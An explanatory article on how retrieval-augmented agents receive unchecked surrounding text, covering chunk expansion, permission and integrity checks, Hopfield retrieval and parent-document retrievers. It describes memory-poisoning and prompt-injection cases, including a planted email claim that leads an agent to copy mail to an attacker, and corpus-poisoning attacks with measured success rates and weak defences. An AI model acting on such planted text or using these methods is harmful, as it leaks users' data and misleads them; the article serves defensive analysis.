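# Retrieval of unvetted surrounding context in retrieval-augmented AI agents

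## What a retrieval-augmented agent checks and what it receives

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a language model text from an external store when it answers a question. The model can then use sources such as a company's current handbook, a case file or last week's email, rather than only its training and what the user types. A retrieval-augmented agent is a language model that also acts through tools, for instance by sending email or running code, and whose actions depend partly on the text it retrieves.

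A retrieval-augmented agent often receives more than the passage that matched its query. It may also receive the rest of the document, other passages that mention the same person, or the conversation behind a stored fact. Designers add this material because a passage is easy to misread without its context. But a check on the matched passage, whether for hostile instructions, accuracy or the user's right to read it, may not have covered the added material. Unvetted context is text that reaches the model without having passed that check.

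### From document to context

*Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) divides the typical pipeline into an indexing phase, which runs in advance, and an inference phase, which runs for each query. During indexing, software cuts every document into chunks, passages short enough to search and quote individually. A separate model turns each chunk into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages about similar things get similar embeddings even when they share few words. A database stores the embeddings.

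When a query arrives, the system turns it into an embedding and looks for the nearest stored embeddings, according to AI risk guidance from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance. The search returns the *k* closest matches, and the system's designers choose *k*.

Suppose an employee asks an agent how much parental leave the company grants. The best match is a chunk of the staff handbook that grants sixteen weeks. The next chunk, which mentions neither parents nor leave, limits the whole section to staff who have finished probation. An agent that received only the match would mislead employees still on probation. To prevent this, an expansion step adds items near the match or linked to it. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) lists such expansion modules among the common building blocks of retrieval systems, alongside the index and the search itself.

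Software then pastes the fetched text into the context, which is all the text the model is given when it answers or acts, including the user's question and the developer's instructions. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that a language model processes the context as a single sequence, with no structural boundary between instructions and data, and cannot reliably tell which source a given part came from. A neighbouring chunk therefore has the same status in the context as the chunk that matched.

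Room in the context is also limited. Palanisamy and colleagues consider context assembly an underexplored weak point, because the answer can be affected by how evidence is ordered, where it is truncated, and whether one piece displaces another. An expansion step that adds ten harmless but irrelevant neighbouring passages can push out the one relevant passage.

### Linked stores, and stores that the agent writes

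Some stores hold a knowledge graph as well as text. Each node in the graph stands for an entity, such as a person, firm or product, and each link stands for a relation, such as "works for" or "supplies". Many retrieval systems also link entities to the documents that mention them. A search can then start from a name in the query and follow links to passages that share no wording with the query, which helps when the answer is spread across several documents.

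An agent's long-term memory is a store that the agent both reads and writes, and that lasts from one session to the next. Hu and colleagues describe it through three operations. Formation picks out what may be useful later from what the agent has just seen or done. Evolution merges this into the store, resolving conflicts and discarding what has little value. Retrieval fetches what is relevant to the current task. They concede that the border with RAG has blurred, but the classical difference is that a RAG system reads a collection someone else maintains, while an agent keeps adding the products of its own work to its memory. If the memory is a graph, the agent may also add and rearrange links.

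According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), OpenClaw, a personal agent that works with its user's email, calendar and files, keeps its memory in a simple folder of text files. These include a daily log for running notes and a curated file for lasting facts, preferences and decisions. The agent can search all the files by meaning and by keyword. Shortly before a long session exceeds the context window, OpenClaw silently prompts the agent to write down whatever it should keep.

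Dash and colleagues distinguish four ways that text enters such a memory. The agent may follow an explicit instruction to remember something, apply a standing policy from its developer (such as a rule to save relevant information), condense a long session into a summary, or turn a completed task into a reusable procedure. In three of these, the model judges what to keep, and anything in the context can influence that judgement, including a web page or a stranger's email. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a feedback loop, in which memory shapes the context and work in that context changes the memory.

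### The part of the context that nobody checked

Set notation makes the problem easier to pin down. An item is one stored unit that the system can fetch: a chunk, a note, a fact or an episode. The seeds *S* are the items from which retrieval starts because they match the query. (In a graph, a named entity can also serve as a starting point.) Expansion adds a further set of items, *E(S)*. The store's contribution to the context is then

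C = S ∪ E(S).

Let *V* be the set of vetted items, meaning those that have passed some stated check. The unvetted context consists of the items that the model received and that are not in *V*:

C \ V.

This set is empty exactly when every delivered item has passed the check. If the system checks only the seeds, *S* is a subset of *V* and the expression reduces to E(S) \ V, so all the unvetted context comes from expansion.

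The unchecked share of what the model receives grows as the system delivers more text with each chunk it checks. If the system retrieves five seed chunks and adds the chunks immediately before and after each one, with no overlaps, the model receives fifteen chunks, ten of them unchecked. If the system instead delivers the whole twenty-chunk section containing each seed, again with no overlaps, the model receives a hundred chunks, ninety-five of them unchecked, even though the system has done the same checking.

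A permission that covers a whole document covers every chunk in it, so a system can return the entire document to a reader with that permission without adding unvetted context of this kind. This guarantee does not extend to linked items, because a link can lead from a permitted document to a forbidden one, or from a harmless memory to a planted one that did not match the query.

Some agents load a memory file at the start of every session, whatever the user asks. This file counts as a seed of every query. If nothing checked it when the agent wrote it, it is unvetted context before expansion begins.

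### Trustworthy text and permitted text

An item is vetted only with respect to a particular check, and two kinds of check matter here. An integrity check tests whether the text is trustworthy, meaning that it is accurate, comes from a known source and contains no planted instructions. A permission check tests whether this user may see it. An item can pass one check and fail the other, since a payroll file can be accurate but off limits to the user, and a public web page may contain an instruction aimed at any agent that reads it.

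If *I* is the set of items that passed the integrity check and *P(u)* the set that user *u* may see, then an item is fully vetted for *u* only if it lies in both:

V = I ∩ P(u).

The unvetted context is then the union of C \ I and C \ P(u), and a system can empty one of these sets without emptying the other. *V* therefore differs from user to user, and changes whenever an administrator changes somebody's rights. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also separates the two kinds of safeguard, because it matches each layer of defence to a point in the pipeline where an attacker can act. It puts the integrity of the store and the provenance of its items (the record of who wrote them and where they came from) in one layer, and access control in another.

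Permission failures and integrity failures can both happen without an attacker. *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, a page from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit whose rankings of software risks are widely used, describes an accidental permission failure. Several groups share one database of embeddings, and a query from one group retrieves another group's business information. The page also notes that bad data can enter a store unintentionally and that sources can contradict one another. For example, a store might hold both an out-of-date handbook section and the current one. An attacker can cause a permission failure deliberately by sending probing queries to extract protected text, and an integrity failure by planting text.

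### Prompt injection and memory poisoning

Prompt injection happens when a model treats text from an outside source as an instruction. *MemoryDojo* (2026) defines the indirect form as an attacker placing the instruction somewhere the agent can access, such as a web page or a document. Researchers have mostly measured the effect within a single session.

Memory poisoning is the placing of false or hostile text in an agent's memory store so that it influences later sessions. Prompt injection is one way to do this, but the stored text doesn't have to look like an instruction. A false statement of fact also works if the agent later relies on it. Dash and colleagues stress that poisoning is more persistent, because it takes only one successful write, while an injected prompt has to be in the context each time it takes effect.

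*ZoneClaw* (2026) describes an experiment in which a user makes a routine request, asking an agent to read the unread email, update its memory file and report anything new. The messages contain three useful facts and a false claim that all outgoing mail is copied to an outside address for audit purposes. With no defence in place, the agent saves the claim alongside the facts and with the same authority, so it comes to treat the claim as an established procedure. In a later session, the user asks the agent to write to a colleague and names no other recipient. The agent relies on the saved claim and adds the attacker's address.

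In a repeat of the test, a monitor examined each write, found the audit rationale plausible, and let the claim into *V*. An empty *C* \ *V* therefore means only that every item passed the check, and the protection is only as reliable as that check.

How often planted text survives depends heavily on the agent's design. Dash and colleagues ran two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, on 3,240 test cases with the same underlying model. Averaged over the types of attack, Hermes stored the planted content in 67% of cases and OpenClaw in 34%. Where the content was stored, it affected a later session in 65% of cases for Hermes and 17% for OpenClaw. Dash and colleagues attribute the second gap to retrieval. Hermes loads its stored memory into the context at the start of every session, while OpenClaw fetches memory only when the agent calls a search tool. The two designs may differ less than this suggests,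 because *Agents of Chaos* reports that OpenClaw also loads its curated memory file in private sessions. The figures come from one model, and in some tests the researchers gave the agent the planted text as a labelled block instead of letting it fetch the text, so the results are better evidence for the difference between the designs than for the rate in everyday use.

Security bodies now treat this as a distinct risk. In December 2025 OWASP (2025) published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, compiled with more than 100 experts, in which the sixth entry, ASI06, is "Memory & Context Poisoning". *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) summarises it as poisoning that changes an agent's behaviour long after the initial interaction, and gives an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini as the example. The entry covers more than memory. *Agentic Security*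 (Sotiropoulos, 2026) includes retrieval stores and the context itself among the things an attacker may corrupt.

A co-lead of the entry explains the reasoning in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026). Cisco researchers had found that installing a project's software dependencies, a routine step that the coding agent Claude Code suggested, could plant text in the agent's persistent memory, where it influenced work on other projects. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, then stopped loading user memories into the system prompt, the part of the context that carries the developer's instructions. The co-lead worries more broadly that other tools still treat memory, summaries and retrieved context as trustworthy by default.

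OWASP covers permission failures mainly in a separate list, for language model applications in general. That list has an entry on vector and embedding weaknesses, which SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists as ninth in the 2026 edition. The 2025 text of the entry recommends permission control and data validation as separate measures. None of the five common risks it names deals specifically with material added through expansion.

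### When a check can run

When a system writes text to its store, it has the full text and the best chance of knowing where it came from. Sotiropoulos recommends validation before storage, but Dash and colleagues report that agents typically have no such step between deciding to remember something and storing it. Research has also neglected this step. Xu and colleagues classified 64 papers as mainly about attacks and 56 as mainly about defences. The attacks in 42 of the attack papers plant content before retrieval, but only four of the defence papers focus chiefly on the integrity of the store. A check at this stage cannot determine whether a requester may see the text, because nobody knows yet who will ask, so it can only attach a label for later use.

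During matching, the system knows the user and the query, so it can drop seeds that the user isn't allowed to see. OWASP's advice to use permission-aware databases applies at this stage. If expansion runs after this filter without a further check, the filter doesn't cover the neighbours that expansion adds.

**After expansion**, the system has the whole of *C* and can test each item in it against the current user's rights. For permission, this is the natural place to ensure that C \ V is empty. For integrity, a check on writing would work equally well if it covered the entire store and no writer could bypass it. Checking after expansion means checking more chunks per query, a hundred instead of five in the example with whole sections. OWASP's Agent Memory Guard, an open-source tool described in Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard*, sits between an agent and its memory and screens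 every read and write. Its read screening would also cover neighbours if the expansion step fetched them through the tool.

A system can still stop a tool call before it runs, for instance by asking the user to confirm a recipient the user never named. This would have blocked the copied email in the *ZoneClaw* test. It does not reduce the unvetted context, because the model has already read the text. A forbidden fact can also reach the user in an ordinary answer unless the system checks answers as well as tool calls.

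## Retrieval by content: similarity search and Hopfield networks

Content-addressable retrieval finds a stored item by its likeness to a cue, not by its name or location. Most RAG systems find their seeds this way. So do many agents' memories, although Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Meets Brain* that some weigh several factors rather than similarity alone. A system that only searches by likeness has no expansion step, but it can still return irrelevant items because the search usually returns a fixed number, whether or not that many are relevant.

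### Why a search for one item returns five

The usual measure of likeness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings and ignores their lengths. For a query embedding *q* and an item embedding *c*, the formula in *Efficient Context Selection for Long-Context QA* (2025) amounts to

s(q, c) = (q · c) / (‖q‖ ‖c‖).

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the products, and the denominator multiplies the vectors' lengths. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the result is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Doubling the second vector to (8, 6) leaves the result at 0.96. A score of 1 means the two embeddings point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

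A top-k search ranks the items by this score and returns the *k* highest. Most RAG implementations keep *k* fixed, according to *Tail-Aware Adaptive-k* (2026). Microsoft's vector search documentation states that a query always returns *k* results if the store holds that many documents, even when some match poorly.

Suppose the staff handbook has one chunk on parental leave and the designers have set *k* to five. The search fills the other four places with the next nearest chunks, perhaps ones on sick pay and sabbaticals, or a manager's note about a colleague's leave request. The employee may have no right to read that note. The note is still a seed, because it was retrieved on its own score, so a system that checks every result will check it. With no expansion, the unvetted context is *S* \ *V*, and checking all *k* results leaves it empty. A team that tests only whether the right chunk comes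 first would overlook the other four.

The alternative is a similarity threshold, which returns every item that scores above some minimum, and may return none. The open-source search engine OpenSearch (2024) offered only top-k for approximate vector search before it added this option, which it calls radial search. Elastic, whose search engine also supports a minimum score, notes that if a filter removes all the relevant documents before the search, a top-k search still tries to return *k* neighbours, however far away they are. With a permission filter, a user who isn't allowed to read the answer would then receive *k* permitted but irrelevant passages, and the model might answer from those. A threshold allows the system to report that it found nothing.

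Thresholds are hard to set because a score of 0.8 may mean a close match with one embedding model and a loose one with another. *Tail-Aware Adaptive-k* finds that methods that cut the list at a large gap between scores are also sensitive to how the scores are scaled, and that they do badly when relevant and irrelevant items have overlapping scores.

*Pre-retrieval Query Clustering for Adaptive Top-k Document Retrieval in RAG Systems* (Xia, 2026) proposes choosing *k* separately for each query, since a fixed *k* fetches too much for simple queries and too little for complex ones. The method measures in advance how many results various queries need, groups similar queries, and gives each new query the *k* recommended for its group. This *k* is meant to achieve around 95% coverage, so it will often still be more than a particular query needs.

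These methods remove text that is unlike the query, but none of them checks the text's integrity. An attacker who plants text will usually try to make it resemble the expected queries.

### How a Hopfield network completes a memory

Hopfield networks are an older form of content-addressable memory in which a neighbouring item can alter the retrieved item itself. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, gives the example of a memory that should retrieve a whole bibliographic reference from only one author's surname and the year, ideally even if the surname is misspelt.

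The network has *N* units, each on (1) or off (0), and a stored memory is a pattern of these states. Every pair of units has a connection strength, *T*. Storing a pattern adds 1 to the connection strength of each pair whose units are in the same state and subtracts 1 for each pair whose units differ. All the patterns share these connections, so their contributions add up.

To recall a pattern, the network starts from the cue and updates its units one at a time, in random order. A unit switches on if its connections from the units that are on add up to more than a threshold, normally zero, and switches off if they add up to less. For example, suppose a network of four units has stored 1100 and starts at 1000. The second unit has a connection of +1 to the first, so it switches on. The third and fourth have connections of −1 to the first, so they stay off, and the network reaches the stored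 pattern, 1100.

Hopfield explains why this process settles down by assigning each state an energy,

E = −½ Σ T_ij V_i V_j,

where *V_i* is the state of unit *i* and the sum runs over all pairs of different units. If each connection is equally strong in both directions, no update can raise the energy. The network therefore moves downhill until it reaches a local minimum, much as a particle slowed by friction comes to rest in a valley. In the four-unit example, the energy falls from 0 at the cue to −1 at the completed pattern.

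The state 0011 also has an energy of −1, although nobody stored it. This storage rule always produces such mirror images, and larger networks have other unintended minima. Hopfield ran a network of 30 units with five stored patterns from random starting states. About 85% of the runs ended in a stored pattern or its mirror image, and 10% ended in stable states with no obvious meaning. The remaining 5% ended very close to a stored pattern.

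A Hopfield network of *N* units can hold only about 0.15*N* random patterns before recall errors become severe. With 15 patterns stored in 100 units, about half were recalled with fewer than five wrong units, and the rest drifted to quite different states. Adding patterns beyond capacity eventually makes all the stored patterns irretrievable, unless the network has a way to forget old ones.

Similar patterns interfere with each other well before that point. Hopfield stored eight patterns in 100 units and varied how many units two of them differed in. When they differed in 30, both usually remained stable. At 20, they were usually distinct but had shifted from the stored versions, and at 10 they often fused into one.

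With a threshold of zero, the network has the same weakness as top-k search, because it almost always settles on some pattern, even for a cue unlike anything it holds. Hopfield calls such a network a "forced categorizer". With a higher threshold, the network is likely to settle with every unit off when given such a cue, which signals that the cue is unfamiliar. A minimum score in a vector database similarly lets a search return nothing when no stored item is close enough to the query.

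### How much of the neighbours gets mixed in

Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, extended the model from ones and zeros to vectors of ordinary numbers, which is also the form that embeddings take. The stored patterns are the columns of a matrix *X*, and the current state is a vector ξ, which starts as the cue. Leaving out constants, the energy is

E = −(1/β) log Σ exp(β xᵢᵀξ) + ½ ξᵀξ.

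The first term falls as the state comes to resemble a stored pattern *xᵢ*, and the second stops the state from growing without limit. Each update lowers the energy, or leaves it unchanged at a resting point, by replacing the state with

ξ′ = X softmax(β Xᵀξ).

The formula has three steps, read from right to left. First, *Xᵀξ* measures the similarity of the state to each stored pattern by their dot product, which equals cosine similarity if all the vectors have length 1. The softmax function then turns the similarities into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising *e* to the power of β times each similarity and dividing each result by their sum. Finally, multiplying by *X* gives the weighted average of the stored patterns. The number β controls how strongly the weights favour the best match.

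Suppose a cue has similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 to three stored patterns, A, B and C. The first update produces these weights:

| Pattern | Similarity to the cue | Weight at β = 1 | Weight at β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.00 |

At β = 1 the output is a mixture of all three patterns, and nearly a fifth of it comes from C, which hardly resembles the cue. At β = 20, C's contribution is negligible, but B still contributes about an eighth. The ratio between two weights is *e* raised to the power of β times the difference in similarity. For A and B that difference is only 0.1, so even at β = 20 the ratio is *e*², or about 7.4.

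If A and B also resemble each other while C differs from both, further updates may never separate A from B. The state can settle near an average of the two, which Ramsauer and colleagues call a metastable state. If no pattern is well separated from the rest, the network settles close to the average of all stored patterns. It recovers a single pattern only when that pattern is well separated from the others. A pattern's separation is its dot product with itself minus its largest dot product with any other pattern, and the bound on the retrieval error shrinks exponentially as this gap grows.

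The number of random patterns that the modern network can store grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, *d*. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − *p*, this number is at least √*p* · c^((d−1)/4), where *c* depends on β and the other settings. The guarantee can be modest in small networks, and is only seven patterns in one of their examples, with 20 dimensions and *p* = 0.001. It also assumes that the patterns are random, but the passages in a real store are not random. Two drafts of the same memo have almost no separation, so a network that stored both would tend to return something in between.

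### One blend or several texts

A document store that retrieves the two best matches to the same cue returns the texts of A and B. Each text keeps its own identifier, author and permissions, so the system can check each one and drop B if the user may not see it. A Hopfield network at β = 1 returns a single vector that is 38% B. Software could log the weights to identify the items in the blend, but it would have to repeat the calculation without B to remove it. The blend is not an item in the store, so whether it belongs to *V* is undefined unless somebody extends the definition, for instance by requiring every item in the blend to have passed the check.

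Similarity search retrieves neighbouring documents together but keeps them separate. An agent can still blend them without a Hopfield network by condensing several notes into one summary. The summary loses its provenance unless the agent records which notes it used.

Ramsauer and colleagues show that the update rule of their Hopfield network has the same form as attention, the operation a transformer (the usual design for a language model) uses to combine information from different parts of its context. The match requires setting β to 1/√d_k, where *d_k* is the number of entries in each of the vectors being compared, and adding learned matrices that transform the inputs. A vector database ranks items without averaging them, so it is not a Hopfield network, and the retrieved texts stay separate until the model reads them. Attention then forms weighted averages of vectors that come from different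 passages.

Another limit of similarity search and Hopfield networks is that neither follows links between stored items. *Predictive Associative Memory* (Dury, 2026) gives the example of a damp staircase that brings back the memory of a fall because the two once occurred together, although they do not look alike. On a synthetic benchmark, similarity search found none of the items linked to the cue only by co-occurrence, while a predictor trained on co-occurrence found 42% of them in its first 20 results.

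### Competition between similar items

Texts stored separately still compete for places in the search results. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Interference Gap*, compared this competition in people and in retrieval systems. They built on the fan effect, the long-established finding that people recall a fact less reliably the more facts they have learned about the same thing. The number of such facts is called the fan.

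In the experiment, 112 participants studied sentences that placed a person in a location, such as a lawyer in a park, and later judged whether they had seen complete sentences before. Guo and colleagues then ran three retrieval systems on similar material. As the number of locations for each person in the sentences rose from one to two to four, participants' accuracy fell from 91.2% to 82.4% to 71.8%. The accuracy of DPR, a standard embedding-based retriever, fell from 94.1% to 76.3% to 58.2%, and then to 44.7% with eight locations, which participants did not attempt.

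Guo and colleagues fitted both declines with the formula

d′(f) = d′₀ − (α/σ) ln f,

where *d′* measures how well the memory separates the right item from its competitors, *d′₀* is its value with no competition, and *f* is the fan. The slope α/σ was 0.41 for people and 0.67 for DPR. ColBERTv2, which compares texts in finer detail, had a slope of 0.53. HippoRAG, which searches a graph of named entities, had a slope of 0.44. Only the difference between people and DPR was clear, because the uncertainty ranges for the other two systems overlapped with the human one.

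Differences between the tasks exaggerate the contrast. People saw a whole sentence and chose between two answers, so guessing would be right about half the time. The retrievers received only the person's name and had to rank one particular sentence first. With four sentences about the same person, the name is not enough to identify the right one, and a random choice among them would be right a quarter of the time. Part of DPR's decline therefore comes from the design of the test.

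The errors involving similar competitors are more relevant to retrieval. When a competitor had little in common with the target, people wrongly accepted it 8.2% of the time and DPR 12.4%. When it was very similar, the rates rose to 23.1% and 41.3%. One explanation Guo and colleagues consider is that people suppress memories they are unsure of, while standard RAG passes on its top *k* results regardless of their scores. They stress that their data cannot establish the cause.

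Designers who cannot rely on the first result have a reason to raise *k* so that the results include the right passage. This also retrieves passages that are similar but wrong.

### Visiting a document without delivering it

Comparing a query with every embedding in a store takes time proportional to the store's size, so large systems use approximate search. A widely used method is Hierarchical Navigable Small World (HNSW), which Malkov and Yashunin (2016) introduced in *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search using Hierarchical Navigable Small World graphs*. In *Poisoning the Neighborhood*, Chen, Wang and Zhang (2026) measured average query times of 70.5 milliseconds for exact search and 0.7 milliseconds for HNSW in a store of 500,000 documents.

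HNSW connects each embedding to a limited number of others near it, forming a proximity graph. The bottom layer of the graph contains every item, and each layer above contains a smaller random selection, so links in the higher layers span longer distances. A search starts in the top layer and keeps moving to whichever neighbour is closest to the query. When no neighbour is closer than the current item, the search continues from that item in the layer below.

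The search broadens in the bottom layer, where it tracks the items it has visited, the candidates whose neighbours it has yet to examine, and the best items so far, up to a limit called *ef*. It stops when the nearest remaining candidate is farther from the query than all of these best items, and returns the *k* nearest of them.

When an HNSW search visits an item, it computes the item's distance from the query. The model never receives the text of items the search merely passed through, so a search can pass through a forbidden document's embedding without putting that document in the context. With *ef* at 128 and *k* at five, up to 123 items on the final list are not returned, nor is anything else the search visited. An expansion step also follows links, but there reaching an item can be enough to deliver it to the model. HNSW's characteristic error is to miss a close match because the search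 never reached it.

### Planted documents that form a cluster

Chen and colleagues studied whether an attacker can exploit this search. Their attacker can place documents in public sources that the target system may later index, but does not know the users' questions, the models' internal settings or the layout of the index. They planted sets of 40 or 60 documents in stores of 500,000 to two million documents. All the documents in a set promoted the same product or practice with the same claim. Most covered particular kinds of question within a topic, and a few covered the whole topic, so that the set would lie close together and the index would link its members.

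The tests covered eight topics in health, lifestyle, finance and safety, with 5,000 generated questions for each. The system gave the five best matches to one of two open models, Llama 3.1-8B or Qwen3-30B. An attack succeeded if the answer adopted the claim and promoted the product or practice. These are the results for Llama with 60 planted documents:

| Store and questions | Documents in the store | At least one planted document in the top five | Attack success |
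|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 500,000 | 89.55% | 42.71% |
| Wikipedia | 2 million | 74.00% | 31.29% |
| Wikipedia, real users' questions | 2 million | 61.45% | 26.04% |
| Environmental health texts | 500,000 | 98.68% | 45.79% |
| Company filings | 2 million | 53.53% | 17.96% |

The 31.29% figure is for the largest Wikipedia store, where the planted documents made up 0.003% of the total. Two earlier attacks, which Chen and colleagues adapted to the same goal, succeeded less than 0.2% of the time against that store.

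In the search traces with *ef* at 128, a search that reached one of the 60 planted documents went on to visit 56 others on average, though at most five could reach the model. In the 500,000-document store with 40 planted documents, all five results were planted for 35.4% of the questions, which left the model with no independent source. Cutting *k* from five to three lowered attack success in the largest store only slightly, from 31.29% to 28.72%.

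The index contributed less than the paper's emphasis on graph structure suggests. Chen and colleagues compared the full set with one that lacked the general documents, under both exact search and HNSW. With a very small search budget (*ef* = 16), including the general documents raised the share of questions that retrieved a planted document by about nine percentage points more under HNSW than under exact search. With a large budget (*ef* = 256), the difference was less than one point. Most of the planted documents' success therefore came from matching the questions well, and exact search would also have found them.

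Successes were counted by keyword matching. On a sample of 4,000 answers, this gave a success rate of 35.84%, compared with 33.60% when GPT-4o judged the same answers, so the reported rates may be slightly high. There were only 77 questions from real users per topic on average. The tests measured what the models recommended, rather than what an agent with tools would have done, and both models are small by current standards.

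Every planted document that reached the model was a seed, so a check on the search results would have covered it. But the available checks could not reliably tell planted documents from harmless ones. A test that flags documents appearing unusually often as neighbours detected none of the planted ones. RAGDefender, a filter that clusters the retrieved documents to find suspicious ones, removed a lone planted document in fewer than a quarter of cases and discarded more than 60% of the harmless documents. Filtering out text to which a language model assigns low probability would have removed about 512,000 harmless documents in order to catch half of a set of 40 planted ones. Rewording the questions made no difference on average, and re-ranking the 50 best matches with a second model lowered attack success by three to five percentage points.

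## Returning a larger passage than the one that matched

The simplest kind of expansion adds text near the match in the same document, page or thread. Designers use it because searching and reading call for passages of different lengths. LangChain, an open-source framework for building applications on language models, includes a *ParentDocumentRetriever* that searches short chunks and returns longer ones. According to its documentation, the embedding of a long passage can lose meaning, while a short chunk can lose its context. For example, the embedding of a long handbook section on parental leave, sick pay and pensions falls somewhere between the three subjects, so a question about any one of them matches it only moderately well.

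The search doesn't use the longer text. GraphRAG's *Parent-Child Retriever*, a guide to the same technique, notes that the longer passages don't need embeddings because the system uses them only to generate the answer.

### Sentence windows

LlamaIndex, another open-source framework, can search single sentences and return each with its neighbours. During indexing, it stores every sentence as a separate item with a copy of the surrounding sentences, called the window. According to LlamaIndex's *Sentence window*, the default window takes three sentences from each side, and the embedding covers only the middle sentence. After the search, another step replaces each matched sentence with its window.

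LlamaIndex's *Metadata Replacement + Node Sentence Window* demonstrates this by asking a question about the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, a system of ocean currents, using a chapter of a climate report. The best match was a sentence predicting that the circulation will decline this century. The window of text the model read began with a sentence about winds and ran past a heading into the next section, on sea ice. An ordinary search that returned two larger chunks missed the subject altogether.

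A filter has to run after the replacement step to cover the whole window. The copies also complicate deletion. With three sentences on each side, a sentence appears in its own item and in the windows of up to six others. If an administrator deletes the item for a hostile sentence without rebuilding the index, retrieving a neighbouring item will still return that sentence.

### Parent documents

LangChain's component keeps short chunks and their embeddings in one store and the longer passages, called parents, in another. One LangChain example uses chunks of 400 characters and parents of 2,000. If the developer sets no parent size, each parent is the whole document as the developer supplied it.

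Each chunk carries its parent's identifier. When a query arrives, the software searches the chunks, lists each matching chunk's parent once, and fetches those parents from the second store. Five matching chunks can therefore bring back five long documents, or only one if they all have the same parent.

### Merging neighbouring chunks

LlamaIndex also offers a retriever that returns a parent chunk only when the search has found enough of the smaller chunks inside it. By default, the software splits a document into chunks of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), splits those into chunks of 512, and splits those into chunks of 128, according to LlamaIndex's *Auto Merging Retriever*. It searches only the smallest chunks.

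The source code in LlamaIndex's *Auto merging* then repeats two steps until neither changes the list of results. It first adds the missing chunk wherever two consecutive results have exactly one chunk between them in the document. It then replaces a parent's chunks with the parent itself if more than half of them are in the list.

Suppose a parent has four chunks, and the first and third appear one after the other in the search results. A merge requires more than half of the chunks, so these two wouldn't trigger one on their own. But the software adds the second chunk to fill the gap, and with three of the four present, the merge adds the fourth. Half of the resulting passage is text the search did not select. The software also gives the second chunk the average of its neighbours' similarity scores, so that chunk could pass a later minimum-score filter even if it has nothing to do with the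 query.

In LlamaIndex's demonstration, a search of a paper on the Llama 2 model returned six chunks, and four of them merged into one parent. The parent also contained two sentences about a graph that were not in any of the six chunks.

The measured benefits of both LlamaIndex methods are small. On 30 test questions, sentence windows scored 4.37 for correctness, against 4.22 for ordinary chunks. On 60 questions about the Llama 2 paper, merging scored 4.27 against 4.21, which LlamaIndex describes as "roughly the same". GPT-4 wrote the questions and judged the answers, and the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered them, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

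### From a statement or summary to its source

The search can also match text that isn't in the document. In LlamaIndex's *Recursive Retriever + Node References*, a summary or a generated question can stand in for a longer chunk. When the search matches one of these, the software follows a reference to the chunk. A check on the summary may miss an instruction planted in the middle of the chunk, because a one-sentence summary of a long passage can easily leave it out.

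*Hierarchical Lexical Graph for Enhanced Multi-Hop Retrieval* (Ghassel, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that splits documents into standalone statements, each making a single claim, such as that one company acquired another. Each statement links to its source chunk and to a record of the document's origin, date and author. The system normally returns the statements rather than their source chunks, which keeps out unrelated sentences. For statements taken from tables, it also adds context from the chunk, such as column headings and row labels, because a figure means little without its unit or period.

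This adds far less text than returning the whole parent, and a system can use the record of origin to check the source before adding anything. Some agent memory systems similarly go from a stored fact to the conversation it came from.

### What a check on the match misses

If every passage a store can return has been checked, expanding a match adds no unchecked text, however long the passages are. In the Llama 2 demonstration, the software produced 1,029 chunks, 795 of them the smallest size. Checking the other 234 as well would cover every passage that merging could return, but the checker would read the paper about three times, once at each chunk size.

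Permission labels create a separate problem when a chunk and its parent carry different ones. A developer using LangChain's component can add a filter to the search, for instance to return only text marked for all staff. In the source code, as LangChain publishes it, this filter applies only to the short chunks, and the software then fetches the parents by identifier without a further check. By default the chunks copy their parent's labels, so the filter gives the right result as long as the labels stay the same. They can diverge in several ways:

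- A setting lets the developer copy only some of the labels. If "confidential" isn't among them, a filter that excludes confidential chunks has nothing to act on.
- An administrator may later restrict the parent without updating its chunks, which are in a different store.
- A scanner may remove a hostile chunk from the search index while the parent still contains the passage. Any other chunk from that parent can then bring it back.

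The parents keep their own labels, so a system can close the permission gap by applying the filter again after fetching them. This may not catch the hostile passage, because the parent's label may be correct. Somebody has to remove the passage from the parent or block the whole parent.

Text that is harmless in each chunk can also become harmful when the chunks are joined. Suppose one chunk ends by telling staff to send completed forms to the address below, and the next begins with an address outside the company. Each looks ordinary on its own, but together they direct the forms to an outsider. A checker that reads the chunks separately could pass both, so it is safer to check the joined passage as the model will receive it.

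### One match in a twelve-chunk document

Suppose a document has twelve chunks, and a search matches one near the middle, which passes a check. Returning two chunks on each side adds four unchecked chunks, and returning the whole parent adds eleven. If each chunk has a probability *p* of being bad, independently of the others, the probability that *m* added chunks include at least one bad one is

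1 − (1 − p)^m.

With *p* at 1%, this comes to about 3.9% for the window and 10.5% for the parent.

It is unrealistic to assume that chunks are bad independently of each other, because chunks of the same document usually share an author and a history. Someone who can edit one paragraph can often edit the next, and a handbook that nobody has updated for years will be wrong in many places. The table below shows how much this clustering of bad chunks matters. In every row, 1% of all chunks are bad and every document has twelve chunks. The figures assume that the search is equally likely to match any chunk and that the check catches every bad match.

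| How the bad chunks are spread | Chance that the parent of a checked match contains a bad chunk | Number of bad chunks it then contains |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10.5% | usually 1 |
| One in each of 12% of documents | 11.1% | 1 |
| Six in each of 2% of documents | 1.0% | 6 |
| All twelve in 1% of documents | 0% | – |

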